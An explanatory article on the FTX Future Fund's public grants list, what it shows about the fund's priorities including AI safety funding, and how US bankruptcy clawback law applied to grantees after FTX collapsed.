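# The FTX Future Fund's public grants list and what it showed about clawback exposure

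## The Future Fund, its published grants and the law of clawback

The FTX Future Fund was a philanthropic fund that supported work on AI safety, preventing catastrophic pandemics and other issues affecting humanity's long-term future. It opened on 28 February 2022 and closed that November, when FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had financed it, went bankrupt. While it operated, the fund published a list of grants on its website, with names and amounts. After the bankruptcy, FTX's new managers had to recover what they could for its creditors, and the law let them demand some past payments back. Anyone could use the list to see who appeared to have received money.

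Lawyers call this kind of recovery a clawback. A recipient's clawback exposure, the amount it might have to repay, depends on how much it received, when, who paid it and what defences it can raise. The list gave the amount and month of each grant.

### How the fund gave money away

The FTX Future Fund said in *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) that it planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and could in principle manage $1 billion. It also posted a version on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers). That version listed four staff (FTX Future Fund, 2022). Nick Beckstead was chief executive, and the others were Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and the philosopher Will MacAskill. Avital Balwit had joined by the end of June.

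The fund's team of four could not review a billion dollars' worth of proposals themselves, so they treated the first year as a test of ways to give at scale. One was an open call, which ran for three weeks, to 21 March, and drew more than 1,700 applications, of which the fund backed 69. Another was regranting, in which the fund gave outside people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars and let them recommend recipients for grants, known as regrants. The remaining grants were staff-led and went to projects the team came across and liked. In its June update, the FTX Future Fund (2022) counted 168 regrants, 25 staff-led grants and the 69 grants from the open call, totaling about $132 million.

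Regranting put some distance between the fund and the people it paid. The FTX Future Fund (2022) explained in its call for applications that regrantors would find recipients, handle all communication with them and submit recommendations. Staff then screened each recommendation, usually in less than 72 hours, mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and fit with the foundation's charitable mission and tax-exempt status. The fund then handled the payment. Regrantors were not employees and could not speak for the fund, which had no plans to publish their names. A student with a summer stipend might therefore have dealt only with an acquaintance who had a regranting budget, and would have had little reason to ask whose bank account the money came from.

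The Future Fund recommended grants, but the money could come from FTX Foundation Inc., from board members' donor-advised funds (accounts at a sponsoring charity, from which the donor recommends gifts) or from other entities. It is also unclear who funded the parent foundation. The EA Forum's *FTX Foundation* entry, which dates the foundation to February 2021, describes it as funded by FTX. The launch post named Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder, as the main donor, with major contributions from three colleagues, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. This distinction made no practical difference to a grantee in early 2022, but in a bankruptcy it matters whether the money came from a company that has filed or a person who has not.

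At least some of FTX's charity money came from the exchange itself. When the fund launched, Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M* reported that FTX had set aside over $18 million for charity, $9.5 million of it from user fees. It is unclear how much of that passed through the Future Fund.

University administrators ran into the problem early. In the comments under the launch post, staff at the University of California, Berkeley, asked for the foundation's full name, address and charitable status in the Bahamas. Someone at the Irvine campus wrote that the university could not confirm that the foundation was a tax-exempt charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Someone at Santa Cruz asked twice, months apart, for similar details to enter the foundation in a database of sponsors.

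### The grants list as a document

In *Future Fund June 2022 update*, Beckstead (2022) announced on 30 June a new grants page and a new regrants page, which together make up the grants list. Each entry gave the recipient, a short statement of purpose, a month, an amount, an area of interest and a funding stream. The grants page covered open-call and staff-led grants, with a filter for each. Neither page had a field for the payer or the date of payment, or any indication of whether the money had been paid. The listed amounts are therefore what the fund recommended, which may differ from what it paid. The fund backed companies as well as charities, and a few of its "grants" were investments rather than gifts.

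The fund described the list as "a wide selection" of its grants, which implies that there were others. The list also changed over time, and its last revision is dated 1 September 2022. Fortune (2022) reported that the fund put its awards at $160 million by then. One reader noticed that a $470,000 grant to Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities, had been on the page as late as 31 August but had since been removed. The same reader found a grant that appeared on the main page but under neither of its two filters. Both discrepancies are small, but someone who had only the September version would not know that the $470,000 grant had been listed.

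On 16 December 2022 a forum user, vipulnaik (2022), reported in *FTX Future Fund's website is down* that every page of the site returned an error and that the last working copy in the Internet Archive, which stores past versions of web pages, dated from about 12 December. A second copy was still up on a site belonging to the company that had apparently designed the original, but another user pointed out that it was the June version, with a lower total. Five days later ben.smith (2022), in *How can I access information about FTX Fund grants*, posted links to archived copies of the grants page from 1 November and the regrants page from 24 October. These are the better record because they include the September revision and were made before FTX failed, when nobody yet had a reason to tidy the list. They may still be incomplete, since ben.smith had expected more grants and a reader who worked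 out a total got $132,745,920, well short of the $160 million.

### The collapse

FTX ran out of money to meet its customers' withdrawals in the second week of November 2022. The Future Fund's staff resigned on Thursday 10 November (Reynolds 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*), and FTX and many affiliated companies filed for bankruptcy the next day. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that funded the Future Fund. They also warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor".

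That warning was about money that had not arrived. Grantees still waiting for a payment now had a shortfall in their budgets, while those already paid worried that they might have to return the money. Many organisations had received one instalment and were waiting for another, so they faced both problems.

### What the law lets an estate take back

Here, "the estate" means the bankrupt FTX companies under their new management, collecting assets for creditors. Each company that filed for bankruptcy is a "debtor entity". FTX Foundation Inc. was not in the original filing. Title 11 of the United States Code gives a "trustee" the power to undo past payments, but in a case like FTX's, the bankrupt company's new managers exercise that power.

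Preference claims cover a shorter period before the bankruptcy filing. They are meant to stop a failing company from paying some creditors in full and leaving little for the rest. Under *11 U.S.C. § 547 Preferences*, the trustee may undo a transfer of the debtor's property if it went to a creditor, for a debt that already existed, while the debtor was insolvent and within 90 days before the filing, or within a year if the creditor was an insider. The creditor must also have received more than it would have in a liquidation, a condition that the law firm Cooley's *Bankruptcy Preferences FAQ* lists with the others. Before suing, the trustee must do reasonable due diligence and take account of the other side's likely defences.

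The preference period covers the 90 days before 11 November 2022, so it began on 13 August. The grants list stopped on 1 September and therefore overlaps with that period by less than three weeks. Entries gave only a month, so nobody could tell from the list whether an August grant fell inside the period. The money may also have moved in a different month from the one listed, so a grant entered for May could have been paid in September.

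Section 547 also may not apply to grants, since a gift that was never promised pays off no debt. But if the fund had signed a binding agreement and then paid an instalment under it, the estate could argue that the grantee was a creditor and the instalment a payment on an earlier debt. The Justice Department's *Civil Resource Manual 58 Avoidance Powers* notes that the requirements for a preference are so strict that trustees often have to challenge a transaction on another ground. For charitable grants, that ground is section 548, which covers fraudulent transfers.

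A "fraudulent transfer" need not involve fraud. Section 548 of the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy* covers transfers made within two years before the filing, and the trustee can win on either of two grounds. The first is that the debtor made the transfer with "actual intent to hinder, delay, or defraud" its creditors. Only the debtor's intent matters, so this ground can apply even if the grantee was innocent. The second requires no bad intent from anybody. The trustee must show that the debtor received "less than a reasonably equivalent value" in exchange, and that it was insolvent, became insolvent as a result of the transfer, was operating with unreasonably small capital, or was taking on debts it expected to be unable to pay. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *The Trustees Power to Avoid Fraudulent Transfers* gives the plainest example, a debtor who gives property away while insolvent.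 A grant fits that description if the payer was a debtor entity and was already insolvent.

Section 547 presumes insolvency for payments made in the 90 days before bankruptcy. Section 548 has no such presumption, so for a grant paid in March 2022 the estate would have to prove the state of the paying company's finances at that time. FTX's appearance of wealth would not help the grantee. *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt* (Gamboa, 2022) mentions an estimate from earlier that year of $24 billion for Bankman-Fried's own fortune, but insolvency depends on what a company owned and owed.

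Every payment the Future Fund arranged falls within the lookback period, which starts two years before the filing, on 11 November 2020. That is fifteen months before the fund opened and about three months before the foundation existed. Congress lengthened the period from one year to two in 2005, but even the old rule would have covered all the fund's payments.

A grant's listed amount can differ from the amount exposed to clawback. Suppose the list shows $1 million for an organisation that received only $400,000 in May 2022 and $100,000 in October, both from a debtor entity. A preference claim could recover at most the $100,000, and only if that payment settled a debt. A fraudulent transfer claim could recover $500,000, less any value the organisation gave in return.

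### Defences, and later recipients

The main defence lets a recipient who took the money in good faith and "for value" keep it, but only to the extent that the recipient gave value to the debtor. The statute defines value as property, or the satisfaction or securing of a debt. An investment may meet this definition. When the fund put $1 million into Manifold Markets, a start-up building a prediction market with play money, the investor was buying a stake in the company. A grant for a summer school is much harder to defend, because even excellent teaching gives FTX's creditors no property.

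A grantee might argue that the grant agreement created a binding debt and that the debtor received value when the payment satisfied it. But if the payment came after 13 August, calling the grant a debt could expose the payment to a preference claim. And because section 548 lets the trustee undo obligations as well as transfers, the estate could challenge the promise itself on the ground that the debtor received nothing for it.

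Section 550 governs whom the estate can collect from. SBLI, the Southeastern Bankruptcy Law Institute, describes the usual remedy as recovery of the property or its value from the recipient. The section also allows recovery from later recipients, which matters for a fund that moved money through intermediaries. If a debtor entity paid FTX Foundation Inc. and the foundation paid a grantee, the foundation is the initial recipient and the grantee a later one. Some chains were longer. The fund's staff gave $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker, expressly so that it could make its own grants. A later recipient has its own defence if it took the money for value, in good faith and without knowing that the original transfer was voidable. Anyone who receives the money from such a recipient in good faith is also protected. A grantee could usually show good faith and lack of knowledge,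 but value would again be harder to show.

Section 548 protects some charitable gifts from claims that do not require proof of intent to defraud. The trustee cannot use such a claim to recover a contribution to a qualified charity if the gift was no more than 15 percent of the donor's gross annual income for the year, or if a larger gift was consistent with the donor's usual giving. But the contribution must come from "a natural person", which excludes gifts from companies. The protection also does not apply to claims of actual intent to defraud, whoever the donor was, or to grants to individual researchers and for-profit firms, which are not qualified charities. A gift of Bankman-Fried's own money would have met the natural-person requirement. However, he was not a debtor in the FTX case, and if the estate could trace his money back to a company that was, it would be challenging the company's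 transfer.

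## What the list shows of the fund's priorities, and what it leaves out

By mid-June 2022, less than four months after it opened, the Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. The fund broke these awards down by area, size and funding stream in its June update (FTX Future Fund, 2022). The totals include unpublished awards, so they are a better guide to the fund's priorities than the grants list alone.

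| Area of interest | Awards | Share of awards | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 76 | 29% | $20M | 15% |
| Effective altruism | 61 | 23% | $34M | 26% |
| Biorisk and recovery from catastrophe | 30 | 11% | $30M | 23% |
| Epistemic institutions | 21 | 8% | $8M | 6% |
| Empowering exceptional people | 18 | 7% | $10M | 8% |
| Other | 17 | 6% | $16M | 12% |
| Values and reflective processes | 13 | 5% | $3M | 2% |
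| Economic growth | 9 | 3% | $7M | 5% |
| Space governance | 7 | 3% | under $1M | under 1% |
| Great power relations | 6 | 2% | $2M | 2% |
| Research that can help us improve | 4 | 2% | $1M | 1% |

AI received the most awards but the third-largest total funding. The average AI award was about $260,000, compared with roughly $560,000 for effective altruism (mostly for the movement's own organisations and events) and $1 million for biorisk (the danger of catastrophic pandemics). "Epistemic institutions" covers forecasting and other ways of helping people form accurate beliefs.

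The ranking of areas by money depends on a few very large awards. Effective altruism's $34 million included about $14 million for one organisation, and biorisk's $30 million included $10 million for one company. Without the largest award in each area, effective altruism and biorisk would both have had about $20 million and AI about $15 million. A single $15 million grant made up nearly all of "Other".

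Across the fund as a whole, 41 awards of $500,000 or more accounted for $109 million, or 83 percent of the money. The 119 awards of less than $50,000 went to nearly half the recipients but totaled about $2 million, so a creditor looking for recoverable money could have ignored them and missed less than 2 percent of it.

### Who chose the grants

The three funding streams had quite different priorities.

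| | Regrants | Open call | Staff-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awards | 168 | 69 | 25 |
| Money | $31M | $26M–$27M | $73M |
| Average award | about $185,000 | about $385,000 | about $2.9M |
| AI | 60 awards, $11M | 15 awards, $5M | 1 award, $5M |
| Biorisk | 11 awards, $1M | 16 awards, $12M | 3 awards, $18M |
| Effective altruism | 41 awards, $7M | 10 awards, $3M | 10 awards, $24M |

AI received the most awards because of the regrantors, who recommended 60 of the 76 AI awards. The fund's own staff made only one AI award outside the open call, though it was large. Staff-led grants were a tenth of all awards but more than half of the money, so the totals by area mostly reflect what four people chose to support directly.

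The list doesn't show that the staff cared little about AI. They had picked the regrantors and set aside more than $100 million for them to use over about six months. Only $31 million of that had gone out by mid-June. If the regrantors had used the full $100 million in the same proportions, AI would have got about $35 million from them, more than any area had received from all three streams by June. The staff also said regranting was the model they were most excited about, and they expected the best staff-led grants to find funding anyway.

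A few active regrantors with an interest in AI safety could have produced much of the pattern in the regranting figures, though. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants, while some very active ones had used up their budgets and received more.

The grants also depended on what applicants proposed. At its launch, the FTX Future Fund said it was particularly keen on "massively scalable" projects, ones that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year productively. In June the staff reported that the open call had brought in some enormous requests, but few projects that could start small and then grow, and fewer new founders than they had hoped. Most of the applications that interested them came from people already working in these areas or already in the effective altruism community. Biosecurity was the exception, as the call brought in work on protective equipment,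 on killing pathogens and on strengthening the treaty against biological weapons that the staff might not otherwise have considered. That helps to explain why biorisk received $12 million of the open-call money and AI only $5 million.

### What the entries were for

A copy of the grants list dated 27 July 2022 has 112 entries, worth about $91.3 million in total. Of these, 46 are regrants worth $14.5 million, and the other 66 are worth $76.8 million.

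Three entries account for more than two fifths of that money. The largest is $15 million for Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker, to spend on research into global priorities, nuclear weapons policy and other causes connected with the long-term future. It makes up nearly all of "Other" in the June totals. Some of it may have supported work in areas that have their own line in the table, but the entry doesn't show whom Longview paid. The second is $13.94 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences, supports student groups and maintains online resources. The third is $10 million for HelixNano, a start-up, to run early trials of a vaccine against all variants of Covid-19.

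A fourth very large award, $7.5 million for Our World in Data, a website that publishes data on global problems, is missing from the July copy but was on the list later. Our World in Data refused the money. Fortune highlighted this award and HelixNano's, and also noted that money had gone to groups close to the fund's board. Those ties might matter in bankruptcy because the preference period is longer for insiders, but a charity with ties to the fund's board is not automatically an insider of the company that paid it.

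The AI entries are more varied. The largest was $5 million for Ought, which was building a research assistant called Elicit on top of a language model. Ought aimed to help people supervise AI systems by following the steps of the systems' work. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, was listed at $1.5 million for theoretical work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. At the University of California, Berkeley, Anca Dragan's project on learning human values was listed at $800,000 and Sergey Levine's on deception and persuasion by language models at $600,000. Gabriel Recchia, a Cambridge researcher, was listed at $380,000 to train language models to find flaws in other models' arguments and to test whether this helped non-experts judge those arguments.

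Besides research grants, the list includes a good deal of money for bringing people into the field. The ML Safety Scholars Program, a nine-week summer course for up to 100 students, was listed at $490,000. AI Safety Camp was listed at $290,000 for its two directors' salaries and the costs of a camp, and AI Safety Support at $200,000 for coaching, events and training. Smaller grants were for contests or for one person to do a few months of research, such as $37,500 for Thomas Kwa to work for three months.

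Spending on AI is hard to separate from spending on effective altruism. Lightcone Infrastructure was listed at $2 million to run the forum LessWrong, hold conferences and keep an office for effective altruist organisations. Many AI safety researchers used LessWrong, so some of that money could reasonably be counted as support for AI safety. A student group or a general conference might also lead people into AI work. The June figure of $20 million is therefore an estimate of what the fund classed as AI, and the amount that helped AI safety more loosely was probably higher.

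The published list has more money for biosecurity than for AI, but most of the biosecurity money was investment, and AI was ahead in gifts. Going by stated purpose, the July copy has 16 entries that are plainly about biosecurity, worth about $22.5 million. Five of these were investments totaling $16.8 million, which leaves less than $6 million in gifts. The investments included $10 million for HelixNano, $3.6 million for AVECRIS and $1 million for Piezo Therapeutics, all of which were working on vaccine technology, and $2 million for Sherlock Biosciences, which was developing diagnostic tests. The gifts included $1.2 million for SecureBio to hire staff for work on screening orders of synthetic DNA, detecting outbreaks early and improving protective equipment. The 31 entries plainly about AI are worth about $12 million, and none of their descriptions mentions an investment.

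Whether a payment was an investment or a gift matters for the defence of having given value, but readers can't always tell which it was from the wording of an entry. The July copy lists Manifold Markets twice, with a $500,000 grant for a charity prediction market and a $1 million regrant to "support" its play-money platform. A reader would learn only from the June update that the $1 million was an investment.

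### The missing awards

The July copy has 150 fewer entries than the fund counted in mid-June, and its total is about $41 million lower. Sorting its entries into the size bands the fund used in June gives a fair idea of what is missing.

| Size of award | Fund's mid-June total | July copy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 119 awards, $2M | 14 entries, $0.5M | 105 awards, about $1.5M |
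| $50,000 to under $500,000 | 102 awards, $20M | 69 entries, $15.1M | 33 awards, about $5M |
| $500,000 or more | 41 awards, $109M | 29 entries, $75.7M | 12 awards, about $33M |
| All | 262 awards, $132M | 112 entries, $91.3M | 150 awards, about $41M |

Many of the missing awards are small grants to individuals, and 70% are under $50,000. The June update mentions more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 for university students to spend the summer on research and study, but the smallest regrant in the July copy is $25,000. The July copy includes only 46 of the 168 regrants, compared with 66 of the 94 other awards.

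But the small grants account for hardly any of the missing money. About four fifths of it is in a dozen awards of $500,000 or more, half of which were regrants. In June the fund gave five examples of its largest regrants, to Ought, the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, the Federation of American Scientists, Manifold Markets and the Public Editor Project. All five are in the July copy and total $9.5 million, but the fund counted 11 regrants of that size, worth $23 million. The other six would have averaged about $2.25 million each, more than the average for the five it named.

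Unless the fund later changed the amounts, the list is missing at least one large staff-led award in both AI and biorisk. The June figures include one staff-led AI award of about $5 million. The only entry of about that size outside the regrants is the Atlas Fellowship, a scholarship programme for high school students. It fits much better under "empowering exceptional people", where the staff also reported about $5 million. In biorisk, the staff reported three awards worth $18 million, but the three largest biosecurity entries in the July copy total only $15.6 million.

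The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems safe, received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation earlier in 2022, according to ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022). The July copy has no entry for it. The grant may be one of the missing dozen, or it may have come after mid-June.

These comparisons are rough. The fund rounded its June figures to the nearest million, and the July copy may include awards made after the June count. If it does, more than 150 of the June awards are missing from it, because the later awards make up part of its total. One person made the copy, which dates every entry 27 July and omits the months that the fund had published. Any copying mistakes would carry over into the table.

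The list was fuller by September, but it is harder to say by how much. The forum reader's total for the archived entries, about $132.7 million, is $41 million more than the July copy's total and happens to be close to the fund's June total. If the reader's total covers both the grants page and the regrants page, the list accounted for about 83 percent of the $160 million that Fortune reported.

ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) interpreted the fund's figures differently. The crypto news site took the $160 million to be the staff's commitments alone and added more than $50 million from regrantors, in which case the September list would have covered only about 63 percent of the money. Fortune's lower total fits the June update better. The fund said then that it was likely to make about $25 million more in grants soon, which would bring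 the $132 million to $157 million. For ChainCatcher's total to be right, awards outside regranting would have had to grow from about $100 million to $160 million in eleven weeks, with no new open call.

These omissions still affect research on the fund. Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, runs a grant tracker that uses the fund's archived site as one of its sources. Manifund last updated that data on 24 August 2026. The tracker can total the published awards, but it cannot get the omitted ones from the archived site.

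### Estimating the money for AI safety

The fund's own figure for AI, $20 million, covers grants only through mid-June. A later survey of AI safety funding, updated in January 2025, estimated that the Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022. By comparison, the survey estimated that Open Philanthropy, probably the largest funder of AI safety at the time, gave about $46 million in all of 2023.

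The survey used the fund's grants database to count projects aimed at reducing the risks of advanced AI, as opposed to problems such as privacy or fairness. It excluded donations after 1 August 2022 because many payments made in the last three months before the bankruptcy had to be returned.

AI grants would have had to grow by $12 million in about six weeks to go from $20 million to $32 million. That is a lot, but possible if AI projects received a large share of the $25 million that the fund was about to award in June. The survey may also have counted some grants that the fund had put under other headings, as with Lightcone. Without a list of the grants behind the $32 million, it is hard to tell how much of the difference each explanation accounts for.

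*Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a newsletter article from the time that summarised New York Times reporting, said the Future Fund had earmarked $30 million for AI safety, including $6 million for projects on the risks of large language models. The article did not name the projects, but the July entries for Ought, Sergey Levine and Recchia add up to almost exactly $6 million. The $30 million figure gives some support to the $32 million estimate, but the two are not independent if the reporters also worked from the grants list.

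The article's headline figure was much larger, at more than $530 million given or promised by FTX to over 70 AI-related organisations. Of that, $500 million went to the AI developer Anthropic, which has no entry in the July copy. Using the $530 million to measure the Future Fund's support for AI safety would therefore overstate that support more than fifteenfold.

AI safety projects may have received less than $32 million. The compiler warned that the figure would be an overestimate if the fund had failed to pay many of the grants. The 1 August cut-off does not rule this out, because a grant listed for May might still have been unpaid in November. The cut-off also does not separate safe money from money at risk, since fraudulent transfer claims could reach the earlier payments too.

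## How recipients and reporters used the list

When FTX filed for bankruptcy, people who had taken Future Fund money wanted to know whether they would have to give it back. Some didn't know if they could pay their rent. Molly Kovite, managing counsel at Open Philanthropy, posted some legal background on the EA Forum within days. She could not advise individual grantees, since Open Philanthropy was her only client, but she had a personal interest because her husband was a grantee.

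### Kovite's advice

Kovite thought payments made in the last 90 days were most at risk. She expected the estate to ask anyone who had received money from a debtor entity in that period to repay some or all of it. To recover older payments, the estate would need a fraudulent transfer claim. She described such claims as less common, harder to prove, and more likely to target large or irregular payments, even if the recipient had done nothing wrong.

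Even recipients of small grants could get a demand letter, because letters cost lawyers very little to send. A grantee who got one could negotiate, and a lawsuit might follow if the two sides didn't agree and the sum was large enough to justify it. Kovite thought this was probably years away, since the estate first had to work out what it owned, what it owed and to whom. One reader mentioned Mt. Gox, an earlier crypto exchange whose creditors were still waiting for their money almost nine years after it failed. Kovite thought the delay was useful because it gave upset people time before they made big decisions. Her husband had received his grant more than 90 days before the filing, but they had still decided not to commit any more of it.

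Readers disagreed about the 90-day claims. One had notes from a call with lawyers who thought preference claims "very unlikely" to apply to grantees, and took that to mean a chance below 10 percent. Another replied that Kovite had only predicted that the estate would ask for the money, and might not have meant that it would win. This commenter thought nobody knew enough yet to estimate the odds.

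A bankruptcy professional in the thread also doubted that preference claims would succeed. FTX Foundation Inc. had not filed for bankruptcy and might have been solvent, and its grants might count as payments in the ordinary course of business, which the law protects. But if the court treated related companies as one (substantive consolidation), the foundation's grants might count as payments by a bankrupt company. Others replied that the estate could pursue grantees as later recipients even without consolidation.

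Much of this depended on who had paid, and grantees could learn more about that from their own paperwork than from the grants list. Kovite told them to check because she believed some had received money directly from debtor entities such as Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. One grantee reported that both the grant agreement and the bank transfer named FTX Philanthropy, Inc., which appears to be another name for FTX Foundation Inc. Even this grantee could not be sure whether the 90-day period applied to the date the foundation paid the grantee or the date a debtor entity paid the foundation, and only FTX's records would show the second date.

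### A worked example

Suppose the list shows $600,000 for a small AI safety organisation, dated May 2022. The organisation was due to receive the money in three equal instalments under its grant agreement. The first arrived in June and the second on 1 September, but the third, due in December, never came. The organisation had spent $250,000 by the time FTX failed.

| | Amount | What it means |
|---|---|---|
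| Listed | $600,000 | The only sum an outsider could see |
| Never paid | $200,000 | A loss, and perhaps a creditor's claim |
| Received | $400,000 | The most the estate could recover |
| Received since 13 August | $200,000 | The most a preference claim could recover |
| Received but not spent | $150,000 | What the organisation could repay from the grant itself |

The estate can't claw back the $200,000 that the organisation never received. If the agreement was binding, the organisation may be able to claim that money as an unsecured creditor, meaning one with no collateral, but Kovite warned that there might be nothing left for such creditors. The claim would be against whoever made the promise. If that was the foundation, the organisation might have no direct claim on the bankrupt companies.

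If a debtor entity made both payments, the organisation's clawback exposure is up to $400,000. If the foundation made them, the maximum is the same, but the estate has to trace the money back to a debtor entity. The exposure could also be zero. One commenter imagined a case in which FTX paid an employee for real work, the employee put the money into a donor-advised fund, and the fund paid the grantee. The estate might be unable to undo the salary payment, and so have no claim on the grant.

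Spending the money does not reduce the estate's claim. If the estate demanded the full $400,000, the organisation would have to find $250,000 elsewhere while doing without its third instalment. Another organisation with an identical entry might have received all $600,000 in June and still have it in the bank, so its exposure would be larger but it could repay everything. An organisation that had turned the grant down would owe nothing.

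### What reporters learned by asking

For *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022), Fortune took several large awards from the fund's website, including $7.5 million for Our World in Data, and asked recipients about them. Max Roser, the founder of Our World in Data, replied that his organisation had applied for a grant, but its trustees had rejected the fund's offer after due diligence. "We have not received any money and will not receive any money from them," he wrote. Fortune published the article on 14 November and added his reply the next day.

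This was one of the largest awards on the list, but it carried no clawback exposure because the recipient had refused the money. If the fund counted the offer in its $160 million total, it made up nearly 5 percent of that total. The list could also mislead someone who searched it for the organisation's name. Even the July copy, which has no entry for Our World in Data, mentions it in two grants to other groups, $2 million for the Swift Centre and $300,000 for Good Judgment, both for forecasts based on its charts.

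Some other entries were accurate to the dollar. *FTX's charitable arm funded three Canadian scholars* (Reevely, 2022) reported that The Logic, a Canadian business site, found three entries with clear Canadian links and asked the universities about them. The University of Toronto confirmed that it had received the listed $492,119 for a platform that collects social scientists' forecasts. Western University confirmed $150,000 for research on resilient food. The University of Ottawa, listed at $250,000 for germ-killing plastics, would not say whether it had the money.

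The Toronto and Western entries were regrants dated June and July, but neither is in the copy of the list from 27 July. Unless the copyist missed them, the fund added them later, so an entry's month is a poor guide to when it appeared on the site. The universities' answers don't establish when the money arrived, either. Toronto said only that it got its grant "well before" the bankruptcy, which could mean before or after 13 August.

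### What the press totals counted

Two widely reported totals, $160 million and $530 million, measure different things. In January 2023, the Wall Street Journal's *FTX Seeks to Recoup Sam Bankman-Fried's Charitable Donations* reported, citing the Future Fund's defunct website, that the fund had pledged more than $160 million to more than 110 nonprofits.

The dollar figure is the fund's own total, but the number of recipients looks like a count of entries on the published list, which left out many awards. Dividing the dollar total by that count gives an average of about $1.45 million, nearly three times the actual average in June. Some of the recipients the article calls nonprofits were companies, including two of its examples, HelixNano and AVECRIS.

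*Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* summarises the New York Times total of $530 million, which covers only AI but includes money from other parts of FTX. The $500 million for Anthropic, apparently the price of FTX's stake in the company, is more than three times everything the Future Fund said it had awarded, so that figure must have come from other records.

Subtracting the Anthropic investment from the Times total leaves about $30 million, which matches the newsletter's figure for the fund's AI safety money. The number of organisations, over 70, also fits the fund's 76 AI awards by mid-June. The Times total seems to be roughly the Future Fund's AI awards plus one corporate investment. At least some of the smaller figures, such as $1.5 million for Cornell, match the grants list, but the $1.25 million for the Alignment Research Center is not in the July copy. The reporters may have had a later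 version of the list or another source.

Neither total is a good estimate of clawback exposure. The $160 million includes awards that the fund had not paid. Most of the $530 million is an investment, for which FTX would have received shares that the estate could sell.

Reuters calculated its own totals from archived copies of the site. Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, counted at least 20 researchers at top universities with grants of more than $100,000 each, and more than $13 million for university-linked projects in all. The July copy has 14 entries that name a university alongside the recipient, worth about $7.6 million in total. Later entries such as Toronto's and Western's probably explain some of the gap, and Reuters may also have counted projects whose entries don't name a university. The article also said the fund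 had "spent" $132 million by June, but that figure was the total awarded, not the total paid out.

### Money returned, lost and replaced

Soon after FTX collapsed, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) decided to return its $1.25 million grant because it thought the money belonged morally, if not legally, to FTX's customers or creditors. This was fairly easy because ARC had spent little of the grant and had other supporters willing to fill the gap. By 2024 it had returned the money, minus legal and administrative expenses.

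Toronto took longer to commit to repayment, and in November promised only to meet any obligations that might arise. On 5 February 2023 the estate asked recipients of FTX money to return it by the end of the month. Three days later the university said it was "in the process of returning the funds in full" (Reevely, 2023, *U of T prepares to return FTX research grant of nearly US$500K*). Western and Ottawa did not answer questions about their plans.

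Other returns involved money that was never on the list. Stanford University promised in September 2023 to return its FTX gifts, according to Blockworks' *Stanford University to return FTX donations worth $5.5M*. Fortune (2023) reported that the gifts were made between November 2021 and May 2022, so some came before the Future Fund existed. The July copy of the list has no entry for Stanford. ProPublica (2022), a nonprofit newsroom, promised to return the $1.6 million it had received of a $5 million grant. The grant was from Building a Stronger Future, the Bankman-Fried family's foundation, which was separate from the Future Fund.

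The recipients who announced returns were mostly institutions with other income, while individuals had less reason to speak up. One grantee in the United States, who asked not to be named, told Howcroft about trying to return more than $150,000. The grantee thought that hundreds of university students had received between $10,000 and $50,000. The fund's June figures show only 119 awards of less than $50,000 in total, so the grantee could be right only if the fund made many more such awards later or other grantees passed money on to students.

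Korbinian Kettnaker began a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at the University of Cambridge in October 2022, expecting $158,000 from the fund for his fees and living costs. The money had not arrived when FTX failed, so he lost the whole grant but had no clawback exposure. His college gave him until 31 January to find another funder, and when he couldn't, he put his place on hold and left the next day. The July copy has no entry for him either.

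Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees whose promised money had not arrived, if they worked on biosecurity, AI risk or building the longtermist effective altruism community. Grantees who had received money but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors could apply too. The form asked how much the fund had promised and how much of that had not arrived, but the grants list showed only the amounts promised.

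Open Philanthropy planned to judge applications by the same standard as its other longtermist grants, while giving some weight to stability. It did not promise to replace any grants, and it expected to reject a possibly sizeable fraction of applications. It was raising its standard at the time and had paused most of its longtermist funding. In November 2022 it recommended $1.25 million over two years to ARC for general support. ARC's FTX grant was for the same amount, which suggests a replacement, although Open Philanthropy already supported ARC.

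One reader asked whether Open Philanthropy would instead guarantee grantees against clawbacks, which might cost less than replacing their money. A staff member said Open Philanthropy did not expect to offer this. Another commenter thought a guarantee could backfire, because the estate would be more likely to sue, and less willing to settle for a small sum, if it knew that someone with money would pay on the grantee's behalf. A guarantee would have to specify whether it covered only what a court could order or also what a grantee felt morally bound to repay.

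### Returning the money or waiting

Arthur Schafer, an ethicist at the University of Manitoba, made the moral argument for repayment, telling Reevely that anyone who finds out they have accepted stolen property must return it to its owner. He did not blame universities for missing a fraud that regulators and auditors had also missed. But he thought they should repay even money they had already spent, drawing on reserves like the ones law societies keep for victims of corrupt lawyers.

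Students have no such reserves. ARC thought the moral question was harder for organisations that had poor prospects of raising more money and had already spent the grant, especially on projects they would not otherwise have done. Schafer's argument also assumed the money was stolen, but no one had been charged when he made it. In January, Bankman-Fried's spokesman was still saying that the donations came from trading profits, but by then Caroline Ellison and Gary Wang had pleaded guilty to fraud, which made it harder to justify waiting for more evidence.

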